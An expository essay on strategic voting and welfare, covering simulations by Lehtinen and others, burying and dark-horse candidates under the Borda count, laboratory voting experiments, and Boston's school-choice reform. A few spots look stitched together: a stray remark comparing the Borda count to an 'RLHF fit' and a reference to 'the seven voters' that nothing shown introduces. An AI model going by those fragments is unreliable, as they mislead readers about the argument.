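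Lehtinen calls this counterbalancing, because strategic votes for a candidate partly offset strategic votes against that candidate, and the difference reflects how strongly people feel. Nobody has to intend this result or know how strongly others feel.

To test the idea, Lehtinen simulated elections with 201 voters and three candidates, running 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions. Every ranking was equally likely. Each voter saw the candidates' honest Borda scores with random errors added, and assumed that everyone else would vote honestly. In some elections, the utility voters assigned to their second choice did not depend on which candidate it was. In others, it was higher for candidate x and lower for candidate y.

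About 60% of voters misreported when the threshold was zero, compared with 10% to 12% when it was 0.25, a rate Lehtinen considered closest to estimates from real elections. Strategic voting raised the Borda count's utilitarian efficiency under almost all assumptions, most of all when strength of preference depended on the candidate. It lowered efficiency only when the threshold was zero and strength of preference depended weakly or not at all on the candidate. Making voters' information less reliable reduced the benefit only slightly.

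Lehtinen also tested the two kinds of misreport separately. Compromising alone raised efficiency whether or not strength of preference depended on the candidate. Burying alone raised it only when that dependence was strong. This gives some practical support to Dowding and van Hees's distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation, though Lehtinen thought it hard to say which kind the results favoured. Because these elections had only three candidates and mostly honest voters, mass burying had little chance of electing a dark horse, a weak candidate whom nobody expected to win.

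### Plurality and approval voting

For larger elections with 2,001 voters, Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, used a different decision rule. Voters estimate the relative chances of a tie for first place between each pair of candidates, and vote for the candidate with the highest expected gain. If t₁₂, t₁₃ and t₂₃ are these chances, a voter under plurality abandons their favourite for their second choice when

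t₂₃(U₂ − U₃) > 2t₁₂(U₁ − U₂) + t₁₃(U₁ − U₃)

Strategic voting helped most under plurality. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) report in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* that it raised utilitarian efficiency from about 35% to as much as 95%.

The low starting point is partly due to the design. When strength of preference depended heavily on the candidate, x almost always had the highest total utility. But every candidate was equally likely to lead on first choices, so honest plurality elected x only a third of the time, as Lehtinen (2010) notes in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*. The rise in efficiency also makes the benefit look larger than it is. If every voter's utilities ran from 0 to 1, x would be worth about 0.58 to the average voter, z 0.50 and y 0.42 in the elections where strength of preference depended most on the candidate.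 Electing x every time instead of a third of the time would raise average utility from 0.50 to 0.58.

The gain under plurality also depends on what voters believe. If t₁₂ and t₁₃ are zero, a voter who even slightly prefers the second choice to the worst will switch, so the vote reveals little about how much the voter cares. When the simulated voters knew only how many first choices each candidate had, they often switched for such slight preferences, which kept efficiency down. Efficiency became very high when their information reflected total utilities and they refused to switch to a candidate they barely preferred to the worst. Lehtinen argues that real voters have some information of this kind, since they can tell a moderate from a candidate who faces fierce opposition. But such information still helps voters considerably in finding the candidate with the highest total utility.

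Under approval voting, honest voters approved every candidate they liked more than average, so their ballots already contained some information about strength of preference. Utilitarian efficiency was high whether people voted honestly or strategically, and higher than under plurality. Counterbalancing was clear in one set of strategic elections, where voters approved their second choice about 87% of the time when it was x, 50% when it was z and 12% when it was y.

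All these results require adding up different people's utilities. To check how much that mattered, Lehtinen stretched the utility scales of voters who ranked x second and shrank those of voters who ranked y second, then did the opposite. Efficiency changed, but strategic voting was still beneficial.

### Why the Condorcet winner does worse

Strategic voting lowered Condorcet efficiency in the Borda simulations, and Lehtinen reports that it typically does so under the other rules too. *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen 2007) gives a three-voter example of how total utility can rise when the Condorcet winner loses. The voters choose between x and y, then between the winner of that vote and z.

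| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | y (1) | x (0.9) | z (0) |
| 1 | x (1) | z (0.9) | y (0) |

The numbers in brackets are utilities. Honest voting elects y, the Condorcet winner, with a total utility of 2. But if everyone thinks x has a 90% chance of beating z and y only a 70% chance, y's two supporters get an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 from voting for y in the first round and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from voting for x. They vote for x, which wins with a total utility of 2.8. Compared with a win for y, each of them loses 0.1 and the third voter gains 1.

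If y's supporters had known everyone's preferences, they would have seen that y was going to beat z and voted for y. The total rose because they underestimated their favourite's chances and had little to lose by giving it up. Worse mistakes can do harm, as in another of Lehtinen's examples, where a voter wrongly believes that the best candidate by both standards will probably lose to z, and helps to elect someone worse.

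Iterative voting raises Condorcet efficiency under plurality because voters who see the count can change their votes, and a close race between two candidates goes to the majority's choice even if its members' preferences are mild. In Lehtinen's models, voters cast one ballot with uncertain information. A majority with mild preferences may not defend its candidate, and it cannot correct the result afterwards. The two kinds of model therefore differ on how often the Condorcet winner is elected, partly because strength of preference affects votes only in Lehtinen's.

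Lehtinen argues that if how strongly people care changes how they vote, it should also count in judging the outcome. Someone who thinks a majority should get its way, however mild its preference, will reasonably see the same simulations as evidence against strategic voting.

### One well-informed manipulator

Ianovski and colleagues found that strategic voting usually lowers welfare. They had small panels in mind, such as judges at a sporting event or colleagues choosing whom to hire, where one person might easily learn how the others plan to vote. In their simulations, one voter knows every other ballot and casts whichever ballot gives them the best result, while everyone else votes honestly.

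They tested 15 scoring rules, which give points for each place on a ballot, with nine models of preferences. The main runs had ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates, with 10,000 elections for each combination. Two of the models used real data, from people's rankings of sushi and judges' rankings of skaters, and these runs varied the number of voters from 3 to 100. They measured welfare in three ways: the winner's total Borda points based on voters' true preferences, the points from the voter who liked the winner least, and the product of all voters' points, which is higher when the total is high and the points are spread evenly.

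The damage from strategic voting depended mainly on how a rule spaced its points. One rule, with five candidates, gives about 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 points from first place to last. Ranking a candidate last hurts them far more than ranking them first helps, so one voter has something close to a veto. Strategic voting did the most damage under rules like this. In the skating model, where nearly everyone agreed on the best athlete, a single judge could still force a worse result under such a rule with 100 judges on the panel. Under the Borda count, a single judge could do this until the panel reached about 50. Strategic voting did very little damage under rules that put most of their weight on the top places, such as 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points.

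Plurality was one of the few rules that consistently gained from manipulation, but it still usually had the lowest welfare. It probably gained because an honest plurality vote records only the voter's first choice. When two other candidates are nearly tied, a manipulator who switches to one of them adds their preference between the two to the count. The manipulator gains, and the other voters have no particular reason to prefer the candidate who would otherwise have won.

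One of the losses was inevitable. Honest Borda ballots elect the candidate with the most honest Borda points, so if those points are also the measure of welfare, a manipulator can't raise it. The study also derives all three measures from rankings and treats each step down a ballot as equally large, so they don't count any strong feelings a voter reveals by misreporting. The results are good evidence about a lone insider on a panel, but they can't show whether Lehtinen's mechanism works.

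### Ten manipulators who often succeed

A manipulation can succeed often and still do little damage. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2012) studies ten voters who want to elect a particular candidate under the Borda count but know only how likely the other voters are to hold each ranking. A computer drew 500 sample elections from those probabilities and found the set of ten ballots that would elect their candidate in the most samples.

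The researchers used ballots from the nine-candidate race in Dublin West in the 2002 Irish election. They gave the manipulators a statistical model fitted to 3,000 ballots, then tested the plan on elections with 100 to 1,000 honest voters drawn from the real rankings. The manipulators often succeeded when they backed one of the two most popular candidates, but honest voters' average loss, measured in Borda points, was at most just over 3%.

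The largest loss came from simulated elections with six candidates and 100 honest voters whose rankings clustered around a common order. Manipulators who backed the second-best candidate succeeded 68% of the time, and honest voters lost 4% on average. Even if all of that loss came from the successful attempts, honest voters would have lost only about 6% per success on average. With 500 honest voters, the success rate fell to 8% and the average loss to about 0.1%.

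The loss is small because a few manipulators can elect only a candidate who was already close to winning and therefore had a lot of support. With nine candidates, each ballot can change the gap between two of them by at most 8 points, so ten manipulators can overcome a gap of at most 80 points. The honest winner has at least the average score, which is 400 points with 100 honest voters and 4,000 with 1,000. A successful manipulation therefore lowers the winner's score from honest voters by less than 20% when there are 100 of them and less than 2% when there are 1,000.

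Lu and colleagues compare the result with what the honest voters would have chosen if the ten manipulators had not voted. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from adding ten voters, which would also have affected the result if they had voted honestly. The calculation also leaves out what the manipulators gain. The study shows that a small, partly informed group does limited harm under the Borda count, but like the study of panels, it uses a measure that honest voting maximises by definition.

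### When only one side is strategic

*Strategic Voting in Open Primaries* (Chen and Yang, 2002) studies elections in which one party lets outsiders help choose its candidate. The party hopes to attract moderate voters, but supporters of the rival party can vote for an extreme candidate who will be easier to beat. The party may end up with a more extreme candidate than if it had excluded outsiders.

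The model, as Ianovski and colleagues describe it, places voters and candidates on a line from left to right and compares welfare when everyone votes honestly, when only the rival party's supporters vote strategically, and when everyone votes strategically. Welfare is lowest when only the rival party's supporters are strategic. It is highest when everyone is, because the party's own members respond to the threat by uniting behind a more moderate candidate. The size of this effect depends on the size of the party, how many outsiders vote and where the candidates stand. *Crashing the Party* (Cherry and Kroll, 2003) found that strategic voting in laboratory primaries was generally uncommon but increased as the primaries became more open.

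### What changes the sign

The number of strategic voters matters less than whether they want similar things. When Lehtinen made a random half of voters strategic under plurality and approval voting, the results fell between those for honest and fully strategic elections. When only voters with certain rankings were strategic, efficiency was usually lower than when everyone behaved alike, because nobody offset their misreports. Efficiency fell more under approval voting than under plurality, which surprised Lehtinen. The Borda count was less affected when one group stayed honest, since even voters with the same ranking can misreport in different ways, some burying their second choice and others compromising on it. Misreports in a school-choice system could be similarly one-sided if some families are strategic and others naive.

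Giving voters more information can raise or lower welfare. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, modelled voters who know almost nothing about each other and try to avoid the ballot they might regret most. These voters nearly always elected the candidate who would have won under honest voting, and the average loss was small. From this and earlier work, they suggest that strategic voting tends to help when voters know a lot about each other and to hurt when they rely on simple rules of thumb. But the lone manipulator on a panel knows everything and usually does harm, and Lehtinen's committee reached a higher total because its members did not know enough. Some uncertainty can help because it makes the strength of people's preferences matter, although full information lets them respond accurately to each other.

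How much strategic votes can reveal about the strength of people's preferences depends on how those strengths are distributed. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews proofs that when voters' utilities are independent and spread evenly over a range, the Borda count's equally spaced points maximise expected total welfare among scoring rules. Under those conditions, strategic voting can hardly improve on honest ballots.

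Strategic voting can help more when many voters accept some candidates as second choices but not others. Lehtinen thinks real elections are often like this, but the simulations assume this pattern.

Whether strategic voting makes the outcome better or worse can also depend on how welfare is measured, as it did for the seven voters. In one of Emery and Wilson's Borda elections, three of the five voters gain from strategic voting, but total welfare in Borda points falls.

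### A simulation that could decide

Researchers could separate these causes by simulating the same elections many times and changing one thing at a time. They would give each voter a utility for every candidate, ideally taken from surveys in which people rate all the candidates. They would then make one voter, a fifth of voters, half or all of them strategic, choosing them at random or from one side. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026), which trains neural networks to serve as voting rules, already does something similar. About 20% of its voters are strategic, and they know only their own utilities, everyone's utilities, or the result if everyone voted honestly.

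The most informative test would break the link between how strongly people feel and how they vote. Each strategic voter would keep their own ranking but decide whether to misreport it based on how strongly another, randomly chosen voter feels. About as many people would misreport, but their misreports would no longer reveal how much they cared. If the gain in total utility disappeared, Lehtinen's explanation would be right. If it survived, it would have come from something else, such as plurality voters revealing their second choices.

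Researchers would also need to score every election by total utility, Borda points and whether the Condorcet winner won. If, in the same electorates, one informed strategic voter lowered Borda points while strategic voting by many uncertain voters raised total utility, both sets of findings would be correct, but about different situations. If total utility rose only when researchers built in a broadly liked candidate, the case for strategic voting would depend on how often real electorates have one.

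## Insincere rankings under the Borda count

The Borda count, which the usual RLHF fit resembles, allows two kinds of insincere rankings, burying and compromising. Burying is riskier because it can give points to an option that almost nobody wants.

An invented election shows the danger.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | A | B | D |
| 47 | B | A | D |
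| 5 | D | A | B |

Honest ballots give A 148 points, B 142 and D 10. A is also the Condorcet winner, and 95 of the 100 voters rank D last. Supporters of A and B can each bury the other's candidate by moving D to second. The results below list points in the order A, B, D.

| | B's supporters are honest | B's supporters bury A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's supporters are honest** | A wins (148, 142, 10) | B wins (101, 142, 57) |
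| **A's supporters bury B** | A wins (148, 94, 58) | D wins (101, 94, 105) |

If both camps bury, D wins as a dark horse.

B's supporters gain from burying only if A's supporters don't bury too. If B's supporters vote honestly, A wins without any burying, but A's supporters may still bury as a precaution. If B's supporters bury, A's supporters do better to vote honestly and let B win than to bury too and elect D. Each camp would therefore vote honestly if it knew the other was burying, but both may vote without knowing.

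A poll of people's true preferences would not prevent burying. It would show A just ahead of B, with D far behind, which makes burying look useful and safe. A poll of how people planned to vote would show D in the lead, giving both camps a reason to stop. But they would still disagree about who should stop, since a camp that stops alone loses to its rival.

### How often could burying work?

Green-Armytage estimated how often voters could change a result by burying or compromising. One set of simulations used 21,474 responses to American surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The simulations held an imaginary election for every possible group of three to six politicians from the same year's survey. They then tested whether each losing candidate would win if all the voters who preferred that candidate to the honest winner buried the winner, or if those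 voters all moved the candidate to the top.

| Rule | Burying, 3 candidates | Burying, 6 candidates | Compromising, 3 candidates | Compromising, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 30% | 54% | 20% | 65% |
| Approval voting | 50% | 83% | 22% | 55% |
| Coombs's rule | 65% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpson's rule | 21% | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| Plurality | 0% | 0% | 29% | 70% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

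Coombs's rule works like instant-runoff voting, but in each round it eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Under approval voting, burying means withdrawing approval from the current winner. This can hurt a candidate the voter likes, but it doesn't give a point to a candidate they dislike. The dark-horse problem is therefore more specific to rules like the Borda count, where a voter can't lower one candidate without raising another.

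Under the Borda count, whether burying or compromising can work more often depends on voters' preferences. When Green-Armytage placed voters and candidates at random in a four-dimensional space of political issues, burying could work in 29% of three-candidate elections and compromising in 12%. When every ranking was equally likely and there were 29 voters, the figures were 23% for burying and 49% for compromising.

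These figures show how often people could be tempted to misreport, assuming nobody responds. The election with 48, 47 and 5 voters would count as open to burying because B's supporters can win if A's supporters stay honest. The simulations don't cover what happens if A's supporters bury too.

The tactic is also simple. In 99% of the survey-based elections where a group could manipulate the Borda count, it could do so by ranking its candidate first and the winner under honest voting last.

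The Borda count gives good results under honest voting but less protection against strategy than some other rules. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested three-candidate elections built from German surveys. With honest ballots, the Borda count elected the candidate with the highest total rating 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for plurality and 94.5% for instant-runoff voting. But some group could have gained by misreporting in 38% of the Borda elections, 23% of the plurality elections and 2% of the instant-runoff elections. The Borda count's advantage over instant-runoff voting is under one percentage point, so a little harmful burying would erase it.

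### Adding candidates to bury a rival under

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) that strategic manipulation would make the Borda count completely unworkable if anyone could stand as a candidate.

Extra candidates make burying more powerful. With m candidates, moving a rival from second place to last lowers the rival's score by m − 2 points. In the 100-voter election, A leads B by six points, so B wins outright if seven of B's supporters bury A. If two more candidates enter and every voter ranks them at the bottom, each burying ballot takes three points from A instead of one, so only three voters need to bury A for B to win outright.

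Adding a candidate can change the winner even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. A wins until B's party nominates a second candidate, B2, whom all 100 voters rank just below B. A then gets 120 points and B gets 140, because all 100 voters give B a point for ranking above B2, while only A's 60 supporters give A one. Green-Armytage found that the Borda count was the most vulnerable of six rules to losing candidates who enter a race to change the winner.

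A limit on nominations would reduce both problems. It would not remove burying, which needs only one weak candidate.

### Why a hopeless candidate may not stay hopeless

People who see that D might win should bury less. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) studies where this adjustment ends. In its voting equilibrium, people vote according to their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates are in close contention, and the result confirms those beliefs.

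Weber's article *Approval Voting* describes an example with three candidates. Of every 100 voters, 30 give candidates 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 10, 9 and 0, another 30 give them 9, 10 and 0, and the remaining 40 like only candidate 3. Candidate 3 is the Condorcet loser and would also lose an honest Borda count.

Consider a voter whose favourite is candidate 1. Burying candidate 2 moves one point from candidate 2 to candidate 3. This can have three effects:

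- It helps candidate 1 against candidate 2 by one point, and the voter prefers candidate 1 by 1 unit of utility.
- It hurts candidate 1 against candidate 3 by one point, where 10 units are at stake.
- It hurts candidate 2 against candidate 3 by two points, where 9 units are at stake.

The possible loss therefore has a weight of 10 + 18 = 28, compared with 1 for the possible gain. Burying makes sense only if a close race between candidates 1 and 2 is more than 28 times as likely as a close race between candidate 3 and either of them.

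If everyone thinks candidate 3 has no chance, all 60 majority voters bury and candidate 3 wins, but if everyone thinks candidate 3 is a serious threat, nobody buries and candidate 3 falls well behind. In equilibrium, a third of the majority voters bury. All three candidates then have about 100 points, and voters are indifferent between burying and ranking honestly.

Candidate 3 starts with the support of 40% of voters, but the same reasoning applies to a candidate with no support. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates A, B, D and 50 rank them B, A, D. If they all think D is hopeless, they all consider it safe to bury their favorite's rival below D. A, B and D then tie with 100 points each, even though every voter likes D least.

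This equilibrium also shows why it is hard for a group to protect itself. In the election with 48, 47 and 5 voters, A's supporters can guarantee that A wins, whatever B's supporters do, if 42 or 43 of them bury B. If only 41 do, B's supporters can force a tie by having all 47 of them bury A. If 44 do, the same response produces a tie between A and D. Voters acting separately would be unlikely to arrive at one of the two numbers that work.

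### Laboratory elections with a close third candidate

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, tested this theory with groups of 14 people and paid each person according to which candidate won. Four people earned the most if Orange won and the second most if Green won. Another four earned the most if Green won and the second most if Orange won. The remaining six wanted Blue and were indifferent between the other two. Everyone knew these numbers.

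If all 14 voters ranked the candidates honestly, Blue would get 12 points and one of the others would get at least 15. But if just two majority voters ranked their second choice last, all three candidates could tie, and if three did, Blue could win.

Under the Borda count, Blue, the Condorcet loser, won 9.7% of elections without polls and 11.1% of those held after a poll, counting a tie as a partial win. Blue never won by more than one point. Plurality elected Blue more often, in 26% of elections without polls and 20% with them. The Borda count therefore kept Blue out more often than plurality did, even though some voters buried candidates by ranking them insincerely low.

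The three candidates' average shares of the points were also close, at about 38%, 33% and 29%. The researchers took this as support for the equilibrium, but honest ballots would produce almost the same averages if Blue's supporters ranked the other two candidates in random order. Blue's wins are better evidence of burying, because honest voting could not have produced them.

The polls suggest that people bury less when they see that burying could elect Blue. Blue led nine of the polls held before Borda elections, but won or tied for first in only one of the nine elections that followed. These polls asked people how they would fill in their ballots, information that the two camps in the 100-voter election lacked. Still, Blue was the first choice of six of the 14 people, so the experiment did not test whether a candidate with almost no support could win.

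### When people know enough to bury

In *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe looked more closely at whether people bury when they can. They formed committees of three from 144 people at the University of Bonn. One member of each committee knew everyone's preferences, while the other two knew only their own.

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
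| Informed | a | b | c | d |
| Uninformed | b | a | c | d |
| Uninformed | c | b | a | d |

The committee gave 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. Honest ballots would elect b with 10 points, ahead of a with 9, c with 8 and d with 3. The informed member could elect a by submitting the ranking a, d, c, b, which would leave a with 9 points and b and c with 8 each. The member would then earn 14 units of experimental money instead of 9.

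In the two versions where informed members did not see the others' votes, only 11% and 17% cast a ballot that would have elected option a if the others had voted honestly. When they saw the votes first, they manipulated the result in 50% and 52% of the cases where they could gain by it. Changing how the options divided the money among the members made little difference.

Caution seems to explain much of the gap. Burying b leaves a only one point ahead, so a single unexpected ballot could elect c and cut the informed member's payment to 3. In the versions where they could not see the votes, 47% of informed members instead ranked b first, which secured their second choice with 11 points to 8 each for a and c. Several explained that they wanted to avoid a bad result. Their caution was reasonable, since about a quarter of the uninformed members did not vote honestly either.

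In a follow-up with 96 people, where nobody had extra information, about the same share of people in those roles misreported, so those dishonest votes were not an attempt to stop the informed member. Kube and Puppe suspect that some of them wanted to do something after taking the trouble to come.

Kube and Puppe regard the rate of about one half as an upper limit for real elections, where strategy is harder to work out. But Ludwin (1978), in *Strategic voting and the borda method*, expected campaign managers to find the best strategy from opinion polls and tell their supporters how to vote. A manager could tell just enough supporters to bury, but if both sides had managers, each would need to guess the other's instructions.

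The experiment also gave only one member of each committee the knowledge needed to bury. Option d, which everyone ranked last, could reach only 5 points when the other two were honest. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the temptation to bury, but not what happens when several of them do so.

### Do opposing misreports cancel out?

Defenders of strategic voting such as Lehtinen expect misreports against different candidates to offset each other, but Lehtinen's Borda simulations included no obvious dark horse.

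The 100-voter election shows what cancels and what does not. If x of B's supporters bury A and y of A's supporters bury B, the scores are:

- A: 148 − x
- B: 142 − y
- D: 10 + x + y

If equal numbers of voters on each side misreport their rankings, A stays six points ahead of B, so the defenders are right that the misreports cancel out between the two strong candidates. But each misreport also adds a point to D, so the critics are right that misreporting can still change the winner.

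The number of voters who must bury for a weak candidate to win depends on the number of strong candidates. In the 100-voter election, D wins outright only if at least 92 of the 95 supporters of A and B bury. That outcome is possible but unlikely, because few people in Bonn buried when they could not see the other votes.

More strong candidates make it easier. Suppose s strong candidates are equally popular and everyone ranks one other candidate last. If a share f of voters move that candidate up to second place, it wins once

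f > s / (2(s − 1))

With two strong candidates, even universal burying produces only a tie. With three, the dark horse wins if more than 75% of voters bury in this way. The threshold falls to 67% with four strong candidates and 56% with ten. If the rate of about one half in Kube and Puppe's experiment is an upper limit, it is below all these thresholds, though close to the lowest. But a dark horse with some real supporters would need fewer voters to bury.

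The effect of burying also depends on how the points are spaced. Nauru, a Pacific island state, elects its parliament with a variant of the Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Under this rule, the 100 voters would still elect A if they were honest and B if only B's supporters buried. But if both camps buried, A would win with about 66 points to 65 for B and 53 for D. The opposing misreports do cancel here, because two second places are worth no more than one first place and D has very few first places.

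To measure how often voters bury candidates in real elections under the ordinary Borda count, researchers would need to know the voters' true rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin report that the French Academy of Sciences quickly adopted Borda's method for electing new members in the late eighteenth century. A society that uses the method today could ask its members for their true rankings in a confidential survey, then compare these with anonymous ballots. If burying were widespread, weak candidates would receive many more second places on the ballots than in the survey.

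A laboratory experiment could test the dark-horse argument. Researchers would tell everyone in a group all the others' preferences, include one candidate whom nearly everyone ranks last, and vary the number of strong candidates from two to five. Some groups would vote without a poll, and others would first see a poll of planned ballots. If the dark horse often wins without a poll but rarely with one, the remedy is better information. If it keeps winning even after polls show it ahead, knowing the danger is not enough to make voters stop burying. If burying stays below the thresholds in every group, the dark horse could still win in theory, but that would be a poor reason to reject the Borda count.

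## School choice in Boston, where only some families were strategic

Burying under the Borda count backfires when too many voters do it. In school choice, the worry is that only some families know how to be strategic, and that they take places from those who don't. School choice is also a good test of whether preventing misreports is worthwhile, because cities have a workable strategy-proof rule they can use. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out such a rule here, because economists assume that each family cares only about its own child's place, which limits how the family can rank the outcomes.

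### How the two procedures work

Families submit a ranking of schools, and each school has a priority order of students. In Boston, having a sibling at the school or living within walking distance raised a child's priority, and lottery numbers broke ties.

The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, assigns places in rounds. In the first round, every student applies to the school at the top of their list. A school with too many applicants takes those with the highest priority, and their places are final. In each later round, students without a place apply to the next school on their list, but only for places still free. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Cambridge and Seattle have also used this procedure.

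Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, uses the same lists and priorities but keeps every place provisional until the end. When a rejected student applies to the next school on their list, that school compares them with the students it has provisionally accepted and keeps those with the highest priority.

In an invented example, schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Ana, Ben and Cleo all like X best and Z least. Ana has the highest priority at X, and Ben has priority over Cleo at Y.

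| Procedure and reports | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, everyone honest | X | Y | Z |
| Boston, Cleo lists Y first | X | Z | Y |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | X | Y | Z |
| Deferred acceptance, Cleo lists Y first | X | Y | Z |

Under the Boston mechanism, Cleo gains by listing Y first. In round one, Ana gets X, and Cleo gets Y because nobody else applies there. Y is already full when Ben applies in round two, so he ends up at Z, although he has priority over Cleo at Y.

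Under deferred acceptance, Cleo holds Y only until Ben applies and displaces her because he has higher priority there. She then applies to X, fails to displace Ana, and ends up at Z. Her misreport gains her nothing, and Ben doesn't need to guess what she will do. Students rejected by a popular school keep the same chances everywhere else, so ranking schools honestly is always at least as good as submitting any other list, if families can list as many schools as they want.

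### Why Boston changed its mechanism

After a 2003 newspaper article about the mechanism's weaknesses, Boston's school officials met with economists who had studied it. The officials accepted that families might be misreporting their preferences but wanted evidence from the city's own records. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes what the economists found.

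Some parents understood the rule very well. A volunteer group in the west of the city advised its members to put either a less popular school first, or a popular one first and a safer one second. The city's guide also suggested that families consider less popular schools to improve their chances.

To find families who had not understood it, the researchers looked for a mistake they could recognise without knowing anyone's true preferences. If more students list a school first than it has places, it fills up in round one, so listing it second is always a waste. Many families seemed to know this. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 students listed it first but only 45 second. Schools that took students from the whole city had no neighbourhood parent group to spread advice, and the pattern was much weaker there. The Timilty middle school had 263 places, and 618 students listed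 it first. Another 536 listed it second and had no chance of getting in.

Of the 15,135 students in the main analysis, 2,910 put two of these oversubscribed schools at the top of their list. The mechanism left 782 of them without a place at any school they had listed. The researchers calculated that 63 of those 782 would have got one of their listed schools if they had left out the second school.

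That is only 0.4% of all students, but the figure covers only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. The total loss is unknown because nobody knows the families' true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, also point out that some of the 2,910 may have had good reason to think their second school would have places left.

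The Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance in July 2005. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, had argued that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise or do it badly. Officials also wanted lists that reliably showed which schools families valued. They considered another strategy-proof procedure, top trading cycles, in which students can in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Payzant preferred deferred acceptance partly because some priorities, such as those for siblings, arguably should not be traded.

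### Honest students lose their priority

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gave a theoretical reason for the city's concern. In its model, every school has a strict priority order. Sincere students report their true preferences, while sophisticated students know everyone's preferences and priorities and choose their best response.

An assignment is stable if no student would prefer a school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. Their theorem shows that the equilibria of the Boston mechanism produce exactly the assignments that would be stable if sincere students had lower priority than sophisticated ones at every school except their favourite.

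This happened to Ben. He had priority over Cleo at Y, but he sincerely listed Y second, which in effect put him below her. If he had also been strategic, he could have listed Y first and kept the place.

There can be several equilibria, and one of them is at least as good for every student as any of the others. Pathak and Sönmez proved that in this equilibrium each sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Switching to deferred acceptance can therefore leave sophisticated students worse off. Cleo, for example, would lose her place at Y. The theorem doesn't imply that every sincere student loses.

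Sophisticated students lose this advantage if every student is sophisticated. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez showed in 2006 that the Boston mechanism's equilibrium assignments are then all stable under the schools' real priorities. Deferred acceptance gives each student the best place they can have in any stable assignment, so nobody does better under the Boston mechanism.

### The case for letting families strategise

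Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda replied that real schools seldom have strict priority orders, because many students have equal priority and a lottery decides between them. Families also tend to want the same schools. In 2007–08, 8 of Boston's 26 ninth-grade schools had more first-choice applicants than places. If students had chosen their favourites independently and at random, about 22 would have.

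When everyone wants the same schools, honest rankings give no reason to favour one student over another. In one example, three students compete for one place at each of three schools, A, B and C, and no student has priority at any school.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three students submit the same list, and the lottery gives each an equal chance of every school, for an expected utility of one third. Under the Boston mechanism, student 3 does better by listing B first, which guarantees a utility of 0.4. The other two then each have an even chance of A or C, for an expected utility that is also 0.4.

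Student 3's misreport reveals how strong the student's preferences are, just as a compromise vote does when a voter likes their second choice almost as much as their first. But here all three students gain, so the argument doesn't depend on adding up different people's utilities.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda proved more generally that every student does at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance if all students rank the schools in the same order, schools have no priorities, and students with the same utilities behave alike. Any student could choose a list at random, with the same probabilities as the student population as a whole. This would give them an average chance at every school, which is what they get under deferred acceptance. The list they actually choose must be at least as good for them as a random one, since they choose it to get the best result.

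Naive students may gain too, because strategic ones avoid the most popular schools. Suppose each school in the example has two places, and there are two students of each type, one naive and one strategic. The strategic student who likes B more lists it first and gets in. The other five then have a 40% chance of A, up from a third. Naive students with the first set of utilities have an expected utility of 0.36, more than the one third they would get under deferred acceptance. But the naive student who likes B more has an expected utility of only 0.32.

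Access to good schools can also improve for students who live far from them. Under the Boston mechanism, a family that ranks another school first may lose its priority at its local school, so some families don't take that risk. In one of the paper's examples, a student living near the worst school has a 25% chance of getting into the best, compared with 20% under deferred acceptance. However, a student who lives near the best school but just outside its priority zone is worse off.

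### Priorities and the veil of ignorance

*Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) showed that the Boston mechanism may no longer be better for everyone once schools have priorities. In one example, three students want A most and C least, and one of them has priority at B. The student with priority has utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Under deferred acceptance, this student can try for A and still be sure of B, so their expected utility is about 0.93. Under the Boston mechanism, if they try for A, another student might take B in the first round. They therefore list B first and get 0.9.

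Students without that priority who value B highly still prefer the Boston mechanism, so neither procedure is better for everybody. But Troyan also compared them from the point of view of students who don't yet know their own preferences or priorities. For these students, the Boston mechanism is better than any strategy-proof procedure that treats students alike, whatever the priorities are. Parents know their own situation when they apply, but a school board choosing a rule for many years might reasonably compare procedures this way.

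Under the same approach, the Boston mechanism can be better even for naive students. *Welfare of Naive and Sophisticated Players in School Choice* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2011) studies three schools that all students rank in the same order. Every student values the first at 1 and the third at 0, but students can differ in how much they value the second. The Boston mechanism hurts naive students who value the second school highly, because strategic students take that school's places first, but it helps those who value it little, because they face less competition at the first school.

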